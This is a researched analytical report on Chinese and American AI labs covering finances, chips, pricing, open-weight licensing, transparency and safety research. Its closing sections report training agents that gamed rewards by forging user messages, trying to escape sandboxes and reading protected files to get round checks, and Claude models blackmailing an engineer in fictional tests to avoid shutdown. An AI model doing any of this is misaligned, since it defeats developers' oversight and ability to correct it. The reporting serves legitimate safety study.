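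Zhipu had 2.3 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, after an operating loss of 3.8 billion that year. In the annual results, the directors of Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Zhipu was then registered, had to justify their view that the company could keep going for another 12 months. They relied partly on the HK$5 billion from its listing and on 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit. By the end of June 2026, Zhipu had tripled its bank loans to 2.2 billion yuan and held 4 billion in cash, enough to cover about 11 months of operating losses at the first-half rate.

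Zhipu's second share sale, in July, ended that worry. The company sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion. That would cover six years of losses at the first-half rate, and the new shares made up only about 4 per cent of the company.

Two months later, in September, Zhipu sold slightly more shares, 21.97 million at HK$714 each, but raised only half as much, about $2 billion. It borrowed another $3 billion through convertible bonds, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). The bonds pay no interest, but lenders may exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each or get their money back in September 2027.

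At December's share price, no bondholder would choose to convert their bonds into shares. Zhipu's monthly filing, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows the full 20.14 billion yuan still outstanding at the end of November. Unless the share price more than doubles, Zhipu will have to repay or refinance a sum nearly ten times its first-half loss. It has the cash for now because the bonds raised it, but it planned to spend about 60 per cent of September's net proceeds on next-generation models, its self-training system and the computing for them.

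### The other labs

The Standard reported that Anthropic's revenue run-rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion earlier in the year. Anthropic's was about 40 times Zhipu's a month later. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu, reported first-half revenue of $116.6 million, up 283 per cent, but its adjusted loss more than doubled. Its run-rate was $800 million, half of Zhipu's.

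The private Chinese startups disclose less. Exame put Moonshot's revenue run-rate at $200 million but gave no date for the figure. In July Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance*. DeepSeek's revenue isn't public. Judging by the size of Liang's contribution, its first outside funding round raised a little over 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

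The Chinese startups can therefore raise billions of dollars. The shortage of money that Li complained about in December 2025 has eased a good deal, but the shortage of chips has not.

### How scarce chips shape strategy

Zhipu faces American export controls on advanced chips. It also lacks computing infrastructure like Alibaba's and rents most of its computing power from other companies. It told shareholders that demand had exceeded its supply since February 2026.

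A lab has to divide its chips between training new models and running existing ones for customers. When demand grows faster than its supply of chips, either research slows or the service gets worse. Zhipu has admitted that shortages at busy times affect the quality of its service. The shortage also ties up cash. Zhipu's advance payments, mainly for computing, rose from 116 million yuan in December to 1.24 billion in June.

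One response is to use each chip for more of the day. Li said Zhipu tries to sell worldwide partly to even out demand, which would otherwise be very high at some hours and vanish at night.

Another is to make each answer cheaper to produce. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. All 320 billion must still be held in memory, however, and memory is where Chinese chips are weak. Zhipu's engineers therefore wrote software that does some extra calculation to move less data, and passes data between chips so that each one stores less. They also assigned one group of chips to process the user's text and another to generate the reply, so Zhipu can enlarge whichever group is overloaded.

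Zhipu says these changes tripled performance on the same hardware. It now runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and says their cost per token for coding is comparable to that of mainstream imported chips. If that is right, export controls have pushed Zhipu to develop an alternative it might otherwise have put off. But these claims are only about running models, so they don't show whether Chinese chips can train the next one.

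Publishing the weights also helps, because anyone who downloads a model runs it on their own chips. But Zhipu earns nothing from that use, and other companies can compete with it by selling access to the same model. Li admitted that it is hard to earn revenue from an open model, because the developer has to compete on speed and stability. His reason for publishing the weights anyway was to make GLM famous. Qwen's open models had made people trust Alibaba's paid service, and he thought that if GLM became famous enough, Zhipu could live on 5 per cent of the business of serving it.

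Zhipu is also looking for a way to earn money from models that run on other companies' chips, and told shareholders it was exploring revenue-sharing deals with foreign computing platforms. Releasing models openly is mostly advertising for Zhipu unless it gets such deals, which would bring in income without using its own chips.

### Prices

The chip shortage pushed prices up at Zhipu, as a shortage should, although it is commonly used to explain why Chinese prices are low. The company raised the price of its Coding Plan by 30 per cent in February and ended its discount for new subscribers. It continued to attract customers as its API prices rose by 83 per cent in the first quarter and reached, on average, about double their January level by late August.

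Chinese models are cheap because their makers had weaker products and many rivals when they entered the market. Li compared Anthropic to Rolls-Royce and Zhipu to Mercedes-Benz, and thought Anthropic deserved its premium. He accepted a very thin margin, hoping running costs would fall. As a rule of thumb, if Anthropic charged $200, Zhipu would charge 200 yuan, which is about $30 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, or roughly a seventh of the price. Zhipu has since raised its prices.

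Cost per task is a better guide than price per token, because a model priced two-thirds lower per token saves nothing if it writes three times as much to reach the same answer. Zhipu's main GLM models have cost about $0.20 per task on the Artificial Analysis index since September 2025, while their scores have nearly doubled. GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.045 per task. Its price per token is a tenth of GLM-5.2's, and Zhipu considers Flash the better model.

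Zhipu raised the price of its best models while also offering a cheap one. Most of its rivals only cut prices, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, which all did so during 2026. In January, Zhipu's chairman predicted that Chinese expansion abroad would force American companies into a price war, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also cutting prices to reduce the Chinese cost advantage, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*.

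Zhipu's figures on prices and costs need care, because they imply a much higher margin than its actual one. It says that its cost per token fell by 80 per cent between January and August while its average API price doubled. In 2025 its cloud business spent 81 yuan to earn 100. With those changes, it would spend about 16 yuan to earn 200, a gross margin above 90 per cent, but the actual margin in the first half was 24.6 per cent.

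Zhipu's growth figures don't match each other either. It reports that token use rose more than 40-fold over the same months. At double the price, revenue should have risen about 80-fold, but the run-rate rose only about 20-fold. Most likely, most of the savings came after June, and much of the new use was under flat-rate subscriptions, on Flash or in trials. Each figure may be correct on some measure, but together they make the business look better than the accounts do.

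### Use and spending

Zhipu tested Flash under the name Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose a model for each request. Zhipu says the model became the most used there within a week. It processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode, and raised their total traffic by over 20 per cent. Mint also describes Chinese models as dominating global use.

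Zhipu and MiniMax together had a revenue run-rate of about $2.4 billion in August, under 3 per cent of the $90 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported between them. Part of the gap is due to lower prices, and part to companies downloading Chinese models without paying the developers. OpenRouter's data also exclude the many businesses that buy directly from a lab. Its users can change models with almost no effort, so the data are a good guide to what developers want to try but a poor guide to what large companies will pay for.

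### Which side is under more pressure

A lab can be under pressure because it lacks the money to survive, because its shareholders paid for growth that it must now deliver, or because a government wants something from it. These pressures push a lab in different directions.

Chinese startups are under more pressure to survive. Alex Liu, a Bank of America analyst, told Bloomberg that China had more than ten AI labs and that they would eventually consolidate, but that nobody could yet say which would drop out first. JPMorgan's strategists don't expect AI models and applications to become profitable until around 2028. But the pressure is uneven. Zhipu had less than a year of cash in June and several years' worth in September. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models with money from other businesses, and DeepSeek has Liang's money.

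The argument that American labs are under more pressure is based on their size. They have to keep finding customers for services that already bring in tens of billions of dollars, at prices they have begun to cut. Li remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic both had very high revenue and large losses. Revenue alone doesn't show which labs are under more pressure, because a lab with 40 times Zhipu's revenue may also have 40 times its costs. But high revenue does make it easier to borrow, buy chips and get through a bad quarter.

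Since Anthropic's listing in November, public shareholders have been able to punish labs in both countries for disappointing results. Zhipu's shareholders are already doing so, and the company now needs to please the market more than it needs cash. Everyone who bought its shares in July or September has lost money, and in January 2027 its pre-listing investors will be free to sell about 178 million shares, more than a third of the company.

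State goals are harder to find in the accounts. Local governments own part of Zhipu, and state-owned customers supported it in its early years. Bloomberg wrote at the time of the listing that the company cared less about profit than about spreading its models. That would suit Beijing, but startups everywhere do the same when investors will pay for growth. The fall in installed sales suggests that Zhipu now depends less on the state as a customer, though it may depend more on the state for chips.

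Ownership affects how far a lab can resist its shareholders. The small investors who trade Zhipu's shares can move the price, but they hold too little of the company to outvote its founders and early backers. Those backers don't all want the same thing. Alibaba and Tencent also finance Moonshot, and Alibaba competes with both startups through Qwen. At DeepSeek, Liang strengthened his control by investing in the funding round, so he has more freedom than most founders to put off revenue or delay a model.

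Delay can cost a listed lab more in market value than in lost sales. Two weeks of Zhipu's revenue at the August rate come to about $60 million. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 26 per cent, cutting its market value by about $24 billion at the day's low. Most of that loss was on paper, but the share price also determines how much money a company can raise, as Zhipu found in September.

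A Chinese rival caused that fall. If Zhipu alone promised to test its models for longer before releasing them, Moonshot or DeepSeek could take its place in the market while it waited. A deal with the American labs would not change that unless it also covered Zhipu's Chinese competitors.

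## What the companies release and what they keep back

Zhipu launched its newest flagship model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026 without releasing the weights. Customers could use the model through Zhipu's coding subscription, its development software or its chat service, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Zhipu said it would publish the weights after completing its safety measures but set no date, as Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* points out. For now, one of the best-known open-weight companies is selling access to its best model without releasing the weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs.

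A model is called open or closed based only on whether its weights are released. A company also decides how others may use the weights, whether to publish a technical report on how it built the model, how much to reveal about the training data, and whether to document the model's safety. Most companies are generous with some of these and secretive about others.

| Model | Weights | Licence | Technical report | Training data | Safety documentation |
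|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 (Zhipu) | Promised, no date | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Public | Own; security review for the largest hosts | Only the one for GLM-5 | Not on the model card | Not on the model card |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Public | Own; separate agreement for hosts above $20 million revenue | Yes | Not on the model card | Not on the model card |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Public, text only | Own; separate licence for some services above $50 million revenue | None at launch | Undisclosed | Not on the model card |
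| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Public | MIT | Yes | Amount given | – |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Closed | Service terms | – | – | – |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | Service terms | – | General description | System cards |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | Service terms | – | General description | System cards |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | Closed | Service terms | Late for Gemini 2.5 | General description | Model cards, late for Gemini 2.5 |
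| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | Service terms | – | – | – |
| Medium 3 (Mistral) | Closed | Service terms | – | – | – |

Dashes mark items not assessed. The entries for Claude, GPT and Gemini describe each company's usual practice, not one particular version.

### Engineering detail and safety detail

The Chinese labs explain in detail how they built their models. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download, gives the number of layers (93), the number of specialised sub-networks, or "experts" (896), and how many experts the model selects for each token (16). Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Qwen gives a similar specification for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek disclosed that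 it trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, though readers can't tell from that figure alone where the text came from.

The model cards for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have no section on safety testing. Zhipu reports in its card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, but lists this among the model's strengths, next to coding. Moonshot mentions safety in a footnote about other companies' models, where it reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused three of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test.

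Zhipu is much more open about how it measured its model's ability. Its footnotes list the number of tasks, the time limits, the websites the model could reach and the changes Zhipu made to some tests. The Italian IT firm noze noticed that Zhipu adjusted the "two hours" allowed in one hacking test for each model's speed, so that a fast model couldn't write more than a slow one. Outsiders can use such details to repeat or dispute the tests.

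The leading Western labs disclose more about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually publish a system card or model card with a major release that describes how they tested for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they added. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec explain how the models should behave, and both companies have published accounts of their own models misbehaving. But Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

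Anyone with enough chips can test Kimi K3, but Moonshot has published little to compare the results with. Anthropic describes its tests at length, but outsiders can't inspect the weights to check them. If the Chinese and Western sides ever negotiated over disclosure, safety documents would be easier to ask for than weights. A Chinese lab could publish its results on dangerous-capability tests without helping a competitor much, whereas an American lab that published its weights would give away its main product.

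### Licences

Most of the leading Chinese labs tightened their licences in 2026. DeepSeek had earlier switched from its own licence to the permissive MIT licence for R1. Many Chinese developers followed by adopting MIT or Apache 2.0, which is also permissive, according to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists for the August version of V4 Pro.

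Moonshot, by contrast, has made its licence more restrictive. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence, printed in full in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, requires a company that sells access to language models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Internal use is exempt. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

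This gives Moonshot some control over the hosts that would otherwise compete with it, a problem Zixuan Li described at Zhipu. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven providers on OpenRouter already offered K3 on the day the weights came out, and that most charged the same price as Moonshot. One day's prices are not enough to establish that the licence was the reason they matched. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" and not "open source".

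Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max works similarly but starts at $50 million and also covers some AI work assistants, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0 (eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). The free download accepts only text and always reasons before it answers, while the version Alibaba sells also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and comes with built-in tools.

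Zhipu dropped the MIT licence for GLM-5.3, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company had kept it. The new licence closely follows MIT but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Zhipu decides what the review covers. The revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. The condition would apply to the largest American cloud companies, but also to Alibaba and Tencent, which own shares in Zhipu. GLM-5.3-Flash is still under the plain MIT licence, and by early September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the larger model.

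The review is unlikely to prevent much misuse. It applies to the biggest hosts, which can monitor their customers and have reputations to protect. A criminal group running GLM-5.3 on rented chips falls far below the threshold for review and would ignore the licence anyway.

Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0 for the models they release openly. Some American open models now have more permissive licences than the best Chinese ones.

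### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to grade disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company obtained its data, what it says about the model, and how it monitors the model after release. The researchers asked the companies to fill in a report, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

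Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average transparency score of 41. IBM came first with 95. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points from the year before, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. The team had made several indicators stricter since then, so part of these drops may reflect harder grading. Among the six companies the team has scored every year since 2023, Anthropic rose from fifth place to second, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

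Open-weight companies scored higher on average than closed ones. But three of the five open-weight companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half overall, so the other two must account for the lead. Publishing weights earns a company some points, but most of the rest depend on written disclosure. Among the closed companies, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, which the Chinese labs routinely publish.

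American companies scored higher on average than the others, mainly because they said more about how people use their models, how they measure the models' effects after release and who is accountable. This is only weak evidence for the contrast between engineering detail and safety detail, because two of the four non-American companies, Mistral and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs, were not Chinese.

The Index has aged quickly. It covers DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)) but not Zhipu or Moonshot. It also measures what companies disclose rather than how they act. IBM's score of 95 probably has a lot to do with its customers. Business buyers ask for documentation, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better than the rest.

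### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Most Chinese labs began publishing weights for practical reasons. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that they share Anthropic and OpenAI's basic aim of building the most intelligent model they can, and that they needed open releases to get users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. An American programmer has little reason to pay for an unfamiliar service from Beijing but may well try a free download. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* gives the same reason for GLM-5.3's permissive terms.

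Foreign customers also have more reason to trust a model they hold themselves, since nobody can withdraw it. The financial company Revolut has had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka. Foreign buyers of American models risk losing access. Anthropic cut off international access to Claude Fable 5 one day before Zhipu released GLM-5.2, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) says developing countries are drawn to Chinese models partly because of this independence from the supplier.

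A shortage of computing power is also a reason to release weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for K3 within days of its launch. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could serve some of the people it had turned away.

The effect on recruitment is harder to document. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured openness because of what it let them build, so a lab that publishes probably finds such people easier to hire and keep. It also gets ideas back from outside researchers. Qwen3.8 uses Gated DeltaNet, a design that academics did much to develop from late 2024 on, and K3 handles long inputs in a closely related way.

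The government encourages all this, though observers disagree about how firmly. Its 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source code, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* advertised that GLM-5.2's weights were freely available. When President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Interconnects took the speech as a direct commitment to open-source AI. The Strategist reads it more narrowly. Xi used a slogan that translates as "open source and openness", which officials have applied since 2017 to research, data sets and software in general. In a statement, the chair of a high-level meeting at the same conference also asked governments to respect companies' choices about intellectual property.

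The wording seems to support the narrower reading, but companies may respond more to the mood than to the text. Alibaba had kept Qwen-3.7 closed, but on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, it said that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist describes the speech as the likely reason. Moonshot's launch of K3 that same week is at least as plausible a reason, because a closed Qwen would have had to compete with a free model that scored higher.

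### Why some hold back

The same technicians at Moonshot said that their marketing team wanted closed models because they bring in more revenue. ChinaTalk had made a similar argument in April, noting that some Chinese labs were already withholding the weights of their latest models and concluding that they could not keep giving away models that cost so much to train. ByteDance releases some models openly but keeps its best image and video generators closed. It can advertise Doubao through its own apps, so it does not need to offer a free download to publicize it.

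Labs have also started to sell models for a while before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with K3 for 11 days, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety work. Zhipu has set no date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights. Xataka suspects a commercial motive, since GLM is now well known enough for Zhipu to charge for it first. Zhipu may have both motives, since the delay gives it time to test the model and a period without competing hosts. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's managers expect to launch GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December. If Zhipu releases the GLM-5.4 weights only after a better model is on sale, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

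A company can still raise prices on models it releases openly. DeepSeek had earlier cut its prices, but in August 2026 it announced increases of up to fourfold for its V4 models, even though the MIT licence lets anyone host them.

Some of the pressure to withhold models comes from governments. Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to its best models. As models have become better at hacking, the safety argument against open weights has also become harder to dismiss. Tang Jie had anticipated a mixed policy in a May 2025 article for the *People's Daily*, which described open and closed source as "two legs" that China's AI industry should use together, open source to develop the ecosystem and closed source to protect national security.

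Meta, the maker of the open Llama models, switched to a closed flagship model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It had already been disclosing less for some time. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score on the Transparency Index had fallen by almost 30 points. It still releases some other models openly.

Meta and Alibaba thus moved in opposite directions within about four months, which suggests that openness depends more on a company's position than on its nationality. A lab that is behind or little known gains much more from giving its model away than a leader or a company that already has billions of users does. The Strategist expects China to become less willing to share weights if its models ever overtake the American ones. That change could leave American planners who treat Chinese openness as permanent unprepared, along with the foreign companies that now depend on it.

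Open weights also affect the American labs' finances. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called them "inherently decelerationist" because a strong free model limits what closed labs can charge, and therefore how much they can invest in their next models. Interconnects accepts the reasoning but doubts the effect is large enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the world's most valuable companies. If Ball is right, Chinese releases slow the most advanced work in the United States while spreading slightly older capabilities everywhere.

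### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, causes so much conflict because closed labs can withhold their weights but not their models' answers. Anthropic and US officials accuse Alibaba and other Chinese labs of doing this without permission. Alibaba denies the accusation.

Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate versions of V4 to be experts in different fields and then used distillation to combine them into one model. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models. American labs' terms of service generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing one.

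Nobody outside the companies can say how much the practice has helped. The Institute for Progress thinks it has roughly halved the American lead, but Interconnects thinks K3 shows that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". K3's architecture supports this second view. A model's answers reveal almost nothing about how its layers are arranged, so Moonshot had to work that out for itself. The company says its new architecture and training methods together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

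K3's high scores are weaker evidence. A lab can learn from an American model and still beat it on some tests because, as Interconnects itself notes, a student model can outperform its teacher.

Each part of the accusation would require different evidence. To show that a lab collected answers, an accuser could let an independent auditor examine its own account records, including payments, shared addresses and the timing of requests. Alibaba is a difficult case because it rents out servers, so suspicious traffic from its cloud might come from a customer. An auditor would have to connect the accounts to the Qwen team.

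To show that the lab then trained on those answers, someone would have to see its training data, because published weights don't settle the question. A model that calls itself Claude may only have been trained on some of the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. Alibaba has not disclosed the training data for Qwen3.8-Max, but its accusers also keep most of their own training data private.

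An accused lab could measure how much distillation helped by training two small models that differ only in whether their training data included the disputed answers. It would have no obvious reason to publish the comparison unless the result cleared it.

The dispute could hinder safety work. To Anthropic, a researcher in Beijing who tests Claude's safeguards by sending it a hundred thousand automated questions looks much like someone harvesting answers. Stricter blocking would stop both, unless the labs agreed on a way to register testers.

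## What safety research the two sides publish

Researchers in China publish about 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from nearly 15 a month in early 2024. Both figures come from the database of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported the earlier figure. Podcast host Nathan Labenz reported the later one in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of his two-week trip in July 2026.

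Labenz says the number of Chinese safety papers has risen more than tenfold since 2023, from a couple a month. Concordia's report gives an average of six a month for most of 2023, so the rise is eight- to tenfold, which is still fast. The comparison with the West is much less certain. Labenz guessed that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. Depending on where in that range the true number falls, China has either caught up already or is behind by a factor of about five. Narrowing this down would require counting Western papers under Concordia's rules.

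### What the database counts

Concordia collects papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, but only if they study large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. This excludes a lot of safety work on smaller models, including much of the Chinese research on interpretability.

The Chinese term for AI safety also covers security. Concordia's count of safety research excludes work on autonomous weapons and on protecting model weights, data and buildings. It includes work on misuse for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, resistance to adversarial attacks, watermarks and deepfake detection. Counting only research on loss of control would give a much smaller number in either country.

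Some research groups are also hard to classify by nationality. Microsoft Research Asia, one of the leading groups in the 2024 report, belongs to an American company. Another leading group was at ByteDance, whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Counting papers gives a benchmark that took a month the same weight as an experiment that took a year. It also leaves out research that companies don't publish, and it can't show whether any company used the results. Concordia tried to judge quality by the senior authors' records. In eight of its 11 leading groups, at least one senior author had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or included in a Stanford ranking of top scientists. Concordia acknowledges that these measures are incomplete and out of date. Scientists can also earn either honour for work unrelated to safety.

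### Universities and state institutes

Most of those 11 groups were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. To qualify, a group needed a member who was among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers usually appear, on at least three frontier-safety papers in about a year. This rule favors professors, who co-author many of their students' papers, and excludes any company team that publishes only one long report a year.

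The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the largest contributor outside the universities. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and built tests such as SALAD-Bench, which covers biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. It also trains its own models, and IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes its main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". Labenz thinks China is visibly below that line, and found that Chinese researchers mostly don't dispute this.

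The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, focuses more narrowly on safety. Its director, Zeng Yi, also tries to persuade officials. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes an article that Zeng wrote in September for *Study Times*, a newspaper used to train Communist Party officials. Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable, and that people must stay involved whenever an AI improves itself. Tang's plan for Zhipu would be hard to reconcile with either demand.

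The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nominal counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, does little research of its own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents the country abroad.

ChinaTalk attributes much of this pattern to funding. Its author estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety groups in China have almost nothing. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and makes foreign grants hard to receive, and most large donors there prefer to fund education. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI therefore needs a place on a poorly funded doctoral programme or one of a handful of jobs. In San Francisco or London,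 the same person could join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that no government or lab yet takes seriously. Labenz traces nearly the whole Western field to such groups.

### What the Chinese companies publish

In his July letter, Tang pledged that Zhipu would research mechanistic interpretability, but five months is too short to judge the pledge by published results. Zhipu's technical papers already describe a more immediate problem called reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Reinforcement learning then strengthens any cheating that nobody catches. Colville found reward hacking throughout the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026. Zhipu, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi all reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test.

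DeepSeek has given the most detail. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Liang Wenfeng, describes the system in which the company's agents train. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so even rare misbehaviour will occur often.

Some agents searched the system's logs for leaked answers. Others forged messages from the user, or tried to replace the program that runs commands, to get around checks. After DeepSeek blocked access to certain files, one agent tried an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files, apparently to read a protected file under another name. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Agents also looked for finished solutions on the internet. They scanned for reachable servers, fetched code from GitHub through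 a service meant for installing software packages, and installed newer versions of programs that already contained the feature the agents were supposed to write.

DeepSeek now uses two standard Linux security tools against this. One restricts which files and internal communication channels an agent can reach, even if the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. The other lets each sandbox connect only to the network destinations on its permitted list. Agents also build many of the training tasks, so DeepSeek gives those agents separate accounts and deletes their leftover files, which might contain the answers.

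These measures limit what an agent can do but don't directly change its inclination to cheat. They may still help indirectly, because a model that can't cheat successfully gets no reward for it and doesn't learn to do it more. We can't tell from the paper whether this works at DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues say that the controls address only part of the problem, but their experiments measure speed, memory and storage, and they give no cheating rates from before or after the controls.

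Alibaba has published more general work. In June its Qwen team argued that training a model for a long time against an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking. In September, Alibaba researchers compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not record whether the attempts succeeded, and Alibaba has an interest in a rival's model looking worse than its own. Still, few companies publish safety comparisons that include their own models' failures.

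Moonshot has disclosed that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems. MiniMax has written candidly about models that gamed their scores on mathematical proofs, but has not said whether those models tried to leave their sandboxes.

TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places the new department on the same level as Seed, the company's AI research division. The department grew out of a data team, and every task in the report is data work, such as finding, cleaning and generating training material. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Better data can make a model safer, but nothing in the report suggests that the department studies deception or loss of control. ByteDance's older Responsible AI team had a clearer research record. In 2023 it published a paper on making language models forget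 selected material, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put the paper on a list of the year's best safety papers.

Safety results for particular models are also rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no equivalent figure for American companies.

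### Two studies from American labs

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It traces the behavior mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act.

The researchers first generated thousands of situations much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the model also explained its values in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1 per cent.

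In a very different set of examples, a person facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers in line with Claude's constitution. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one to fit the constitution better, and when the team skipped that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

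Anthropic had trained its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The blackmail test therefore made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on a fixed set of tests, because a company could pass by training its model on them and would then learn less about the model from the results.

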